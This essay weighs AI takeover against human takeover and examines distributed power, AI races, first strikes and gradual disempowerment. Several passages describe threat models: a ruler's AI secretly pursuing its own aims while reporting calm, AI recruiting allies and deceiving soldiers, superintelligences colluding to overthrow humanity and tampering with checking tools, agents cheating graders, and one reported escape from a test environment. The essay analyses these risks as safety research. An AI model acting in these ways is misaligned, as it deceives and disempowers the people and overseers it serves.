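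Kokotajlo's conclusion seems more likely to be right, because extinction is irreversible and training has moved in the direction that worried Davidson. But the margin is uncertain, and a fairly humane AI would be much better than a sadistic dictator. Better security is one precaution that makes sense either way, because it would make it harder for a would-be dictator to steal an obedient superintelligence and would let a developer slow down without handing its work to a rival.

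### Rulers who only think they are in control

The two kinds of takeover can also overlap. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pointed out that anyone who took over the world with AI would rely on it to observe, decide and act, while an AI that took over would start out inside a human organization. A small group might therefore seize power with AI that it believed was loyal but that was pursuing its own aims.

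Suppose a president's AI systems disarm the army units that oppose him, take over communications and report that the country is calm. Loyal AI would do this, but so might AI with its own aims, because the coup would put it in charge of the army and remove the judges, auditors and rival companies that could have exposed it. The president couldn't easily tell which kind he had, because both would obey orders that suited them. If he later gave an order that didn't suit the AI, it might refuse, and he might have no other forces to call on.

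According to Gibbs, Christiano warned that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power. Some could end up protecting the AI because they thought they were resisting a dictator, and soldiers could follow its orders believing they came from their president.

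Human takeover looks worse if the ruler's AI might really be in charge. In the model with the narrow human spread, a human takeover scores −1.5 and an AI takeover −2.8, so a 30% chance that the AI is in charge lowers the average for an apparent human takeover to −1.9. The chance could be fairly high, since plotters have to work quickly and secretly and can't ask independent experts to examine their AI. The ruler might govern for years without finding out, because an AI that was achieving its goals would have no reason to tell him.

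## What distributed power means, and the case for it

If a ruler's AI might secretly be in charge, somebody outside his circle needs to be able to find out and respond. Distributed power is supposed to make this possible by leaving several actors able to check one another. But people use the phrase for very different arrangements, some of which would do little to prevent a takeover.

### What is spread out, and among whom

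A society can distribute AI systems, control over them, the compute that runs them, or the benefits they produce. Distributing one of these doesn't guarantee that the others are distributed. A billion people might use the same model while one company could change it or switch it off. A government could pay every citizen a share of the profits from AI while one official controlled all the AI systems.

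Control is the ability to direct a system, alter it and shut it down. It matters most for preventing a takeover. Compute matters too, because a system is little use to anyone without the chips to run it.

Power can also be distributed at one level and concentrated at another. The main levels are states, companies, the branches of a government, and citizens. A standard measure from economics shows how much the level matters. If the holders' shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the effective number of holders is:

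N = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …)

Five equal holders give N = 5. If one of six holders has 90% and the other five have 2% each, N is only 1.2. The United States has about 72% of AI compute and China about 10%, so N for countries is between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on how the rest is divided. Google owned about a quarter of AI compute, so if no other company owned more, N for companies was at least 4. The same chips are therefore much more concentrated among countries than among companies. N doesn't measure whether the holders would oppose one another.

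### Four hard cases

Suppose two rival dictatorships with equally strong AI divide the world between them. Neither can impose its will on the other, so power is distributed between states, but everybody still lives under the control of a small group. The division has some value, because one dictator could fall or have a change of heart even if the other did not. But this arrangement falls far short of what most supporters of distribution want, and a single war or merger could end it.

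It is harder to judge whether power is distributed when five leading companies are in one country. A customer refused by one can go to another, and the companies can test each other's models. But the same government has authority over all five, and if it can make them all obey, it alone holds the power. Whether it can do so depends on the courts and the legislature, so the number of companies may matter less than the separation of powers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns the government's power over such a company, and the courts have so far ruled both ways.

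An international project whose members hold vetoes has one AI system but several controllers. Whether this counts as distributed power depends on what the members can veto. If each member can block new uses of the AI, a single honest government can prevent an abuse, but a veto over shutdown would let a single dishonest one keep an abuse going. The vetoes also have to hold in a crisis. The country that hosts the data centre could send in soldiers and ignore the vetoes, unless the members had, for instance, divided up the cryptographic keys needed to run the model.

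Open models distribute power only if compute is fairly widely spread too. Anyone can download Kimi K2.6, but serving many users takes a rack of expensive chips. Its developer can't take back or secretly change downloaded copies, which protects users from being cut off. But in a contest that depends on running millions of copies, the owners of the largest data centres would still win.

### Rivals, mistakes and people without a voice

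The simplest argument for distributing power is that rivals can stop anyone who abuses it. This assumes that the rivals notice the abuse, are strong enough to stop it and want to do so. The last assumption is the weakest. Countries often tolerate cruelty inside other countries because intervening could mean war, and two AI powers might agree to leave each other's subjects alone. Rivalry between states therefore protects better against world domination than against tyranny at home. Preventing tyranny at home requires checks inside the country.

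Distribution might also make mistakes easier to correct. Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit*, their plan for OpenAI, that "concentrated power creates fragility", while widely shared power makes societies more resilient and adaptable. Their only evidence is a general appeal to history, and OpenAI profits from wide access to its products. Still, there is good reason to expect something like this. If five countries try different policies, people can compare the results, and the countries that chose badly can copy the others. A single world ruler has nothing to compare his policy with, and his officials may be afraid to report that it failed.

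This argument holds only if the other actors can see the mistake and survive it. An engineered plague released by one careless actor could kill people everywhere before anyone learned from it.

Some mistakes also harm those who can't complain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, notes that much past progress against discrimination came from its victims, who protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future developers could design digital minds that never complain about mistreatment. Spreading power among people doesn't give these groups any, but it makes it more likely that someone with power cares about them. That helps only if that person can persuade or bargain with the rest.

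### Leaving values open

A small group that locked in its rule could also lock in its values. Distributing power would preserve more views and leave more time to find out which are right. Whether this matters depends on which views a powerful ruler would end up with. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictatorship had a good chance of turning out well. On this view, the dictator would ask a superintelligence what is truly valuable, understand the answer and want to act on it. If these readers were right, it would matter much less who won.

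Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people with different moral views will keep agreeing about what is valuable. Today such people agree on the value of health and wealth, partly because these help with almost any aim. With advanced technology, people could pursue their ultimate aims much more directly. Somebody who values only pleasure might want a life of uninterrupted bliss with hardly any desires, while somebody who values the satisfaction of desires might consider that life nearly worthless.

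They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. A superintelligent adviser could correct their factual errors and faulty logic, but this may not be enough to make them agree, especially if there are no objective moral truths. Even two people who both wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are best. The ruler may also have no interest in asking for the adviser's help.

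The best objection to distributing power is that a dominant power can sometimes spread good values faster than a group of equals would. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after losing a war. But this depends on who dominates. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Distributing power guards against the wrong side winning, though good values may spread more slowly as a result.

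### Trade between groups with different values

Groups that never agree might still be able to trade. A millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because the coins matter more to him than to most of their owners. People can trade for moral reasons in the same way. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

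Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine this on a cosmic scale. Most people might want a pleasant, fairly conventional society, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, each group would have almost everything it wanted.

The gains from trade depend on how much each group needs to get most of what it values. Suppose two groups each hold half of all resources. The first can get 99% of what it values from 1% of the resources, while the second gets value in proportion to the resources it has. Without trade, the second group achieves 50% of what it could. The first group might hand over nearly all its share in return for a promise that nobody will use those resources cruelly. The second group would then achieve 99%, and the first would lose almost nothing.

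But if both groups' gains rise in proportion to resources, and each considers the other's projects worthless, each starts with 50% and neither can gain without the other losing. An exception is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "hybrid good", such as a society that is both very blissful and very wise, which could satisfy both people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom. Similar views can be the hardest to combine. Two people who both value worship but believe in different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

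This is a serious problem if, on the correct moral view, more resources are always better. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if 0.1% of all people are altruistic, about 1% of those who always want more resources will be. If everyone had equal resources, these altruists would start with only about 1% of that group's resources, and trade might not add much.

Trade also depends on political conditions. Some people with power, though perhaps as few as one in a million, must hold the right moral view and want to act on it. They must be able to make agreements that everyone keeps, and superintelligence might help by enforcing contracts. Power must not be too concentrated, because a small ruling group may not include anyone with the right view. If one person in 1,000 has it, a group of ten people chosen at random has about a 1% chance of including one, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes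 at least one. Real rulers aren't chosen at random, but the example shows the advantage of a larger group.

Even in a large group, the majority can prevent trade by banning whatever a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have criminalized. Somebody who cares only about pleasure might say that these laws ban some of the best things money can buy. Democracy alone is therefore not enough, and minorities would also need rights or resources that the majority couldn't take away.

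### What threats do to the argument

Threats are the biggest danger to this kind of bargaining. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would be better if Alice had never been involved. The people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

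If people do carry out threats, a few could outweigh a lot of good. Suppose that 5% of all resources go into carrying out threats, and that each unit used this way does ten times as much harm as a unit does good elsewhere. The good comes to 95 and the harm to 50, for a net value of 45 out of a possible 100. At 10%, the good is 90 and the harm is 100, so the net value is −10, which is worse than if nothing existed.

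The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusions about whether trade would produce a future close to the best possible one. The answer depends on which moral view is correct, since value has an upper limit on some views, while on others more resources can always produce more.

| Correct moral view | A few threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a limit; good can make up for bad; bad doesn't count much more | Likely | Likely |
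| Value has a limit; good can make up for bad; bad counts much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a limit; good and bad are counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no limit; bad doesn't count much more | Uncertain, and unlikely if few other views are compatible with it | Unlikely unless other views are compatible with it |
| Value has no limit; bad counts much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

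Preventing threats makes the biggest difference in the second and third rows. But Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all the different groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They also say they haven't studied the problem in depth. There is little public research on threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

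Distributing power makes extortion possible as well as trade, and this is the best argument against relying on trade as a reason for distribution. A world ruler with no rivals has much less reason to make or fear threats. MacAskill is cautiously optimistic. He once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5% to 10%.

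### Wider access and more data centres

OpenAI prefers to spread power by letting as many people as possible use strong AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that power will belong either to a handful of companies that control superintelligence or to people in general, and that the second is much better. In June, Altman and Pachocki set a goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

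How much power this would give people depends on how much compute comes with it. If eight billion people equally shared 100 million agents, a number within Li and Bye's forecast, each person would get about 18 minutes of an agent's work a day. A company that kept even 1% of the agents would have a million working on its plans around the clock.

Wide access distributes the benefits of AI and some ability to compete, but the provider keeps control. It can raise prices, change the model or reserve a better one for its own staff. Altman accepts that access is not enough and wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. But he says OpenAI may at times have to give up some of its users' empowerment to make society more resilient, and he doesn't say who would decide when.

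Spreading data centres across countries can distribute some control, because a host government can cut off the electricity or seize the building. Altman says OpenAI is pushing to build data centres around the world, but he presents this as a way to spread prosperity. If 20 percentage points of the American share of AI compute moved to many smaller countries, the effective number of countries would rise from about 1.9 to about 3.6. This would shift power only if the hosts could use the chips without permission from the American companies that owned them. If a host could only shut its site down, that would help against an abusive owner with few other sites but not against one with many.

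### One Western project or several

Some people want the United States and its allies to combine their AI companies into one project, like the Manhattan Project. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) think it is very unclear whether this would be good overall. They tentatively guess that it would be bad, because it would concentrate power.

The best argument for a single project is security. One project gives spies and thieves fewer places to attack, and Western companies would no longer have to race each other. But the security advantage would be smaller if a government could protect several projects equally well. A merged project might also employ as many people as the separate ones did, so just as many could leak its secrets.

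A big government project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the companies' chips might speed up American progress and widen the lead, which could make the race less intense, but it might also persuade China to speed up. The project could instead be slow and bureaucratic, and fewer teams would try out fewer ideas. Some people would welcome a slower project because it would leave more time for safety research, but not if it let a less careful rival take the lead.

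Having several projects would keep control distributed among companies, but not necessarily among states, since all the companies might answer to the same government. The projects would also have to remain close in capability. If one gained a lead as large as that in the earlier six-month example, having a second company would make little practical difference. Power could even be better distributed with a single project that a legislature, courts and allied governments could each stop than with five companies that all obey one unaccountable executive.

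This is why Hadshar and Davidson recommend improving either arrangement rather than trying to bring about a single project. Their advice seems right, because most of the protection comes from who can inspect and stop a project. Rules about who has those powers take time to establish and would be harder to add once a project had a large lead.

### A joint international project

Governments could also build advanced AI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this idea, though Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to take it further. In an interview about the series, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar discusses projects led by the United Nations, a single government, private companies or a coalition of countries. One possible model is Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.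 An AI project modeled on Intelsat would treat AI as commercial infrastructure that its members own together, rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment.

The voting rules would determine whether the members shared control. Suppose the leading country has 55% of the votes. If decisions need a simple majority, the other members can only give advice. If decisions need two thirds, the leading country has to win over members with about another 12%, and the others can block it by voting together. But the leading country can then block every decision too, including one to shut the system down. A sensible treaty might require a large majority to expand the system's powers and only a small minority to pause it.

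The leading country would have to want such a treaty. It would give up the most, and a country that expects to win alone has little reason to join. The suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines could offer it a secure supply, but this offer is worth most before the leader has pulled far ahead.

A joint project with real voting rights distributes control among its members, but it does nothing directly for countries outside it or for the citizens of a member dictatorship. It also concentrates the AI itself. If every government gave up its own program and relied on the shared system, no independent system could examine it, and a hidden flaw could affect all of them at once. The members could reduce this risk by having two teams within the project build separate systems, but this would cost more and lose some of the benefit of pooling their chips.

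### The proposals of late 2026

In November 2026, governments and companies put forward several plans for keeping AI under human control. Human control guards against AI systems that pursue their own aims, but it doesn't settle which humans are in charge, since an AI that always obeyed a dictator would also be under human control.

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 participants for talks in Paris and online. Macron said they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on November 9. The text, which Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organization can manage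 all the risks alone.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that they promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA says the agreement lacks means of enforcement. It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. A shutdown mechanism constrains the AI, but it doesn't constrain the developer unless somebody else can use it, so the Paris Call does little to distribute control. With shared alerts, outsiders would at least learn sooner when something had gone wrong.

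Britain wants a broader agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. The compact has four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should report risks and incidents to governments and the public. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine, and kept away from bad actors.

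Burnham says elected governments must shape the future of AI, which would move some power from companies to states. But the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose governments are not democratically elected. So far, the plan mainly constrains developers by making them more open. It would distribute control if the independent experts, or governments acting together, could stop a developer from training or using a dangerous model. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which should clarify how far the plan goes.

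The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But competition also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, by OpenAI's account, an agent escaped from a closed test environment in September and the company then paused training and testing of its strongest models, which set it back against its competitors. If every leading company had to stop at the same limit, a careful one wouldn't fall behind.

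A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To measure how capable models are, OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, its loss and perplexity are:

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n

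perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower scores, so under a limit, companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor the resulting models well enough.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but he doubts that loss would work well as a limit. It measures a model after it has learned from text but before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Models learn to cheat their graders by being rewarded for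 results, so a poorly chosen limit might make loss of control more likely.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Two weeks is enough for some extra tests. But if efficiency doubled every nine days, as in the earlier example, it would roughly triple in that time. A company that waits a fixed time therefore gives up more progress as development speeds up, and in a close race it may be tempted to drop the rule.

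Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, and will verify safety practices and report incidents. This would spread knowledge of what happens inside the company, which any outside check requires, but it wouldn't give the evaluators the power to stop anything.

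Altman and Brockman's limits might help keep power distributed, even though they would constrain companies without giving anyone else control over them. If the leader had to wait six months at a limit, a rival six months behind could catch up. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. A developer that ignored the limit could catch up in the same six months and then go past the limit.

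## How a world of several powers could still go wrong

Even if developers haven't agreed on any limits, each can usually move faster by skipping tests, and each has to worry about which tests its rivals are skipping. Distributed power therefore has its own dangers, some of which grow with the number of powers.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

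A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

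s = μ/(en)

In this model, n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much skill affects the result relative to shortcuts. If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as μ rises.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two examples. In the first, the teams are bitter rivals and shortcuts help a lot (e = 1, μ = 2). In the second, rivalry is milder and skill matters more (e = 0.5, μ = 5).

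| Whose capability teams know | Bitter rivals: 2 teams | Bitter rivals: 5 teams | Milder rivals: 2 teams | Milder rivals: 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

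In the model, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close behind, which is likely with five teams. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But Armstrong and colleagues found that publishing every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own, if enmity between teams is low and skipping precautions helps a team a lot. They also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

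Most of the plans for more openness described in the last section are compatible with this result, because they would reveal how careful rivals are, while the result concerns knowledge of how capable they are. A company that could see its rivals running every test would have less reason to skip its own.

Enmity is probably the easiest part of the model to change. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities and μ at 2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Governments could reduce enmity by sharing the benefits of AI or by promising the losers a say in how the winner uses it.

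Another reply is that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. People who favour racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. For illustration, suppose a country scores 3 if both sides go slowly, 4 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing then scores higher whatever the rival does. But if the rival is 90% likely to race when the country races and only 30% likely when it goes slowly, going slowly averages 2.1 and racing averages 1.3.

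This argument can persuade two governments that watch each other closely, but it works less well with many developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even if all developers are responsible but disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone. A developer that is losing may also take bigger risks, which is the finding in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

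### One destructive actor among many

A reckless developer is dangerous even when only a few organizations have powerful AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology gave millions of people the means to cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both beneficial and harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

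Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps advancing, at some point the devastation of civilization will become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so would greatly harm them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

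Bostrom's main example is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to use one, that would still be about 8,000 people. Reducing their number would help surprisingly little. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers moves only 0.3 of a power of ten along that scale, or 6% of the range, so the risk falls by about 6%. Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5% to 10%.

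Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective policing could protect the world against this kind of black ball. Everyone might have to wear a tag with cameras and microphones while AI checked the recordings for suspicious activity. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that the less likely it is, the weaker his case for surveillance. Bostrom also says almost nothing about the drawbacks, one of which is that the system would be extremely useful to a small group that had seized power.

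When power is distributed, the risk of an attack depends on how many people hold it. Five governments with superintelligence would be five possible attackers, each with a lot to lose. If everyone on Earth had a personal AGI, as OpenAI hopes, there would be billions of possible attackers, and the safeguards on those systems would have to work almost every time.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks technology can make defence easier instead. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called for speeding up defensive technologies in particular, an approach he named "d/acc". In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he explains how this might work against an engineered plague. Better air filtering and ventilation might cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. He thinks the combined 18-fold reduction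 would stop even measles from spreading. In computer security, he expects defenders to win eventually, because developers with good AI can find the flaws in their software before they release it.

Buterin calls this armouring the sheep instead of hunting down the wolves. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that sometimes there is no choice but to hunt the wolves, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. In the comments on the same post, Yudkowsky asked why, before AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of it. His example shows that people may fail to build a defence in time even when it is useful and probably feasible.

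Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, so he and Buterin disagree less than it seems. But developing protective technologies first doesn't help if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances. Defence looks promising against germs and hackers, but much less so against nuclear bombs. Buterin's approach also needs an early start, because installing air filters in every large building would take years. He accepts that his arguments are weaker if superintelligence comes soon.

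### War before a rival pulls ahead

Another kind of vulnerability, which Bostrom calls a "safe first strike", needs only two states. During the early Cold War, American plans leaned towards attacking first in a crisis. The danger had eased by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had weapons that could survive an attack, especially on submarines. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, so each side would have had to fear that the other was about to strike.

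Superintelligence could bring about such a world if it found the submarines. It could also give states a reason to attack before then. A country that expects a rival to dominate it next year may prefer to fight this year, while it still can. Suppose it values staying independent at 100, domination by its rival at 20 and war now at 40. If q is the chance that the rival will dominate it, waiting is worth 100 − 80q, so the country does better by attacking when q is above 75%.

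If the country expected decent treatment and valued being dominated at 60, war would never be the better choice, however far ahead the rival was. How a winner would treat the losers may therefore matter as much as the size of its lead. But a promise of decent treatment is hard to believe, because nobody could enforce it once the winner dominated everyone. To make the promise credible, the leader would have to give up something in advance, such as votes in a joint project or control over some of the chips.

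Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike help too, because they make war worse for whoever starts it. If war is worth only 5, the country waits even when it is sure that its rival will dominate it. This is probably the best reason to expect peace among several nuclear powers. But a country that believed AI was about to make its missiles useless would have a reason to use them, or threaten to, while they still worked.

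Critch and Krueger warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) that a military or terrorist organization developing AI might use an unsafe system in a desperate attempt to defeat its competitors by force. A government that did this would be risking its own survival as well as its enemy's. Bostrom imagines a similar choice in 1945. If physicists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure, their leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

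Bostrom notes that a first strike would be much less tempting if the powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of two or three governments is hard, but far easier than changing those of every potential terrorist.

### AI systems that side with each other

The case for several powers assumes that their AI systems check one another. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, thought the superintelligences might instead join forces. If all of them had aims of their own and none was loyal to people, they would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Every owner would then lose, whatever the balance of power between them.

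Another commenter replied that people could outbid the conspiracy. If three AI systems took over together, each might get a third of everything. People could offer one of them 80% to fight the other two. If the takeover were certain to succeed, the AI would gain from accepting as long as it estimated at least a 42% chance that people would keep their word.

Thane Ruthenis objected that humans couldn't enforce the deal. The AI could accept, defeat its rivals with human help and then take the remaining 20%. It could also tamper with any tool it gave people to check its honesty. Finnveden agreed that a revolt by all three wasn't certain but doubted that people would credibly offer so much. So differences between AI systems might delay a takeover, but they are poor protection if none of the systems cares about people.

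It is therefore important that at least one of them has good aims. Suppose that each of three systems has a 30% chance of having bad aims. If the chances are independent, the chance that all three have bad aims is less than 3%. If the three developers used the same flawed method, so that the systems are either all good or all bad, the chance is 30%. The researcher Abram Demski fears something close to the second case, because companies train AI with similar methods and data, and a model can pick up another's behaviour from text the other has written.

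Developers could lower the risk of collusion by using separate data and training methods, and by limiting how their systems communicate. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien report that groups of OpenAI agents have already worked together to cheat on tasks. But those agents belonged to one company, and systems with different owners would also have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep it secret from people who wanted to catch them.

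Tom Davidson concludes from Buterin's argument that, if defence can keep up, a single company that solves alignment might protect everyone, even if the others fail. This would be a reason against merging all the companies into one project. Kokotajlo doubts the careful company could keep up. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making AI safe to set a company back by more than that. Davidson thinks even a six-month delay would be acceptable, because an AI takeover that depended on new factories and equipment would take years to prepare. Their disagreement is largely about how much an AI could do with software alone.

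### Losing influence without a takeover

None of these dangers would exist if every AI obeyed its owner and the owners kept the peace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could still lose control of their future. Economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems could not function without people.

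The economy is the simplest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for work about 60%. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies make what people want. If AI does the work, wages disappear and most people have much less say in what the economy produces. They might still live comfortably on benefits or investments while a growing share of activity served other purposes. In a worse case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy until even necessities became too expensive.

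Culture depends on people in a similar way. Ideas and customs have spread through people, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep harmful ones going.

States would change, and coups would become easier, because rulers would no longer need ordinary people's taxes, work or cooperation. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to write laws that few people could understand.

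People in general could lose their influence even if every AI is obedient and no owner wants that to happen, because owners who hand over more decisions to AI tend to beat their competitors. Suppose companies run by people start with 90% of a market and grow 5% a year, while companies run by AI start with 10% and grow 20% a year. The companies run by AI would have 30% of the market after ten years and 62% after twenty. Buterin makes the same point about countries in *My techno-optimism*. He thinks it would be very unstable for people to keep giving orders to machines far more intelligent than themselves, because societies that let the machines decide would outcompete the rest.

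Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only shift the problem, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. Limits on AI would slow a country's economic growth, so the countries whose citizens had the least power might end up with the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving each person an AI delegate to argue for their interests. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

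Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees and thinks every known option looks horrible. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic. It argues that people would have time to understand a slow problem and respond to it with help from powerful AI, whereas a sudden takeover might become obvious only too late. It also warns that refusing to hand control to AI with good aims could be a serious mistake. Other critics add that anybody with a truly obedient AI could ask it where events were heading and what to do about it.

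These objections seem strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose control, because an owner whose AI really obeys can still tell it to stop. The objections are weaker when applied to people who own little, since good advice doesn't help somebody with no money, job or vote that counts. The more likely danger is that most people lose their influence to a fairly small class of owners, who might later lose theirs to AI. Waiting is also risky, because people are best placed to demand lasting protections while their work is still needed.

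### One project or five

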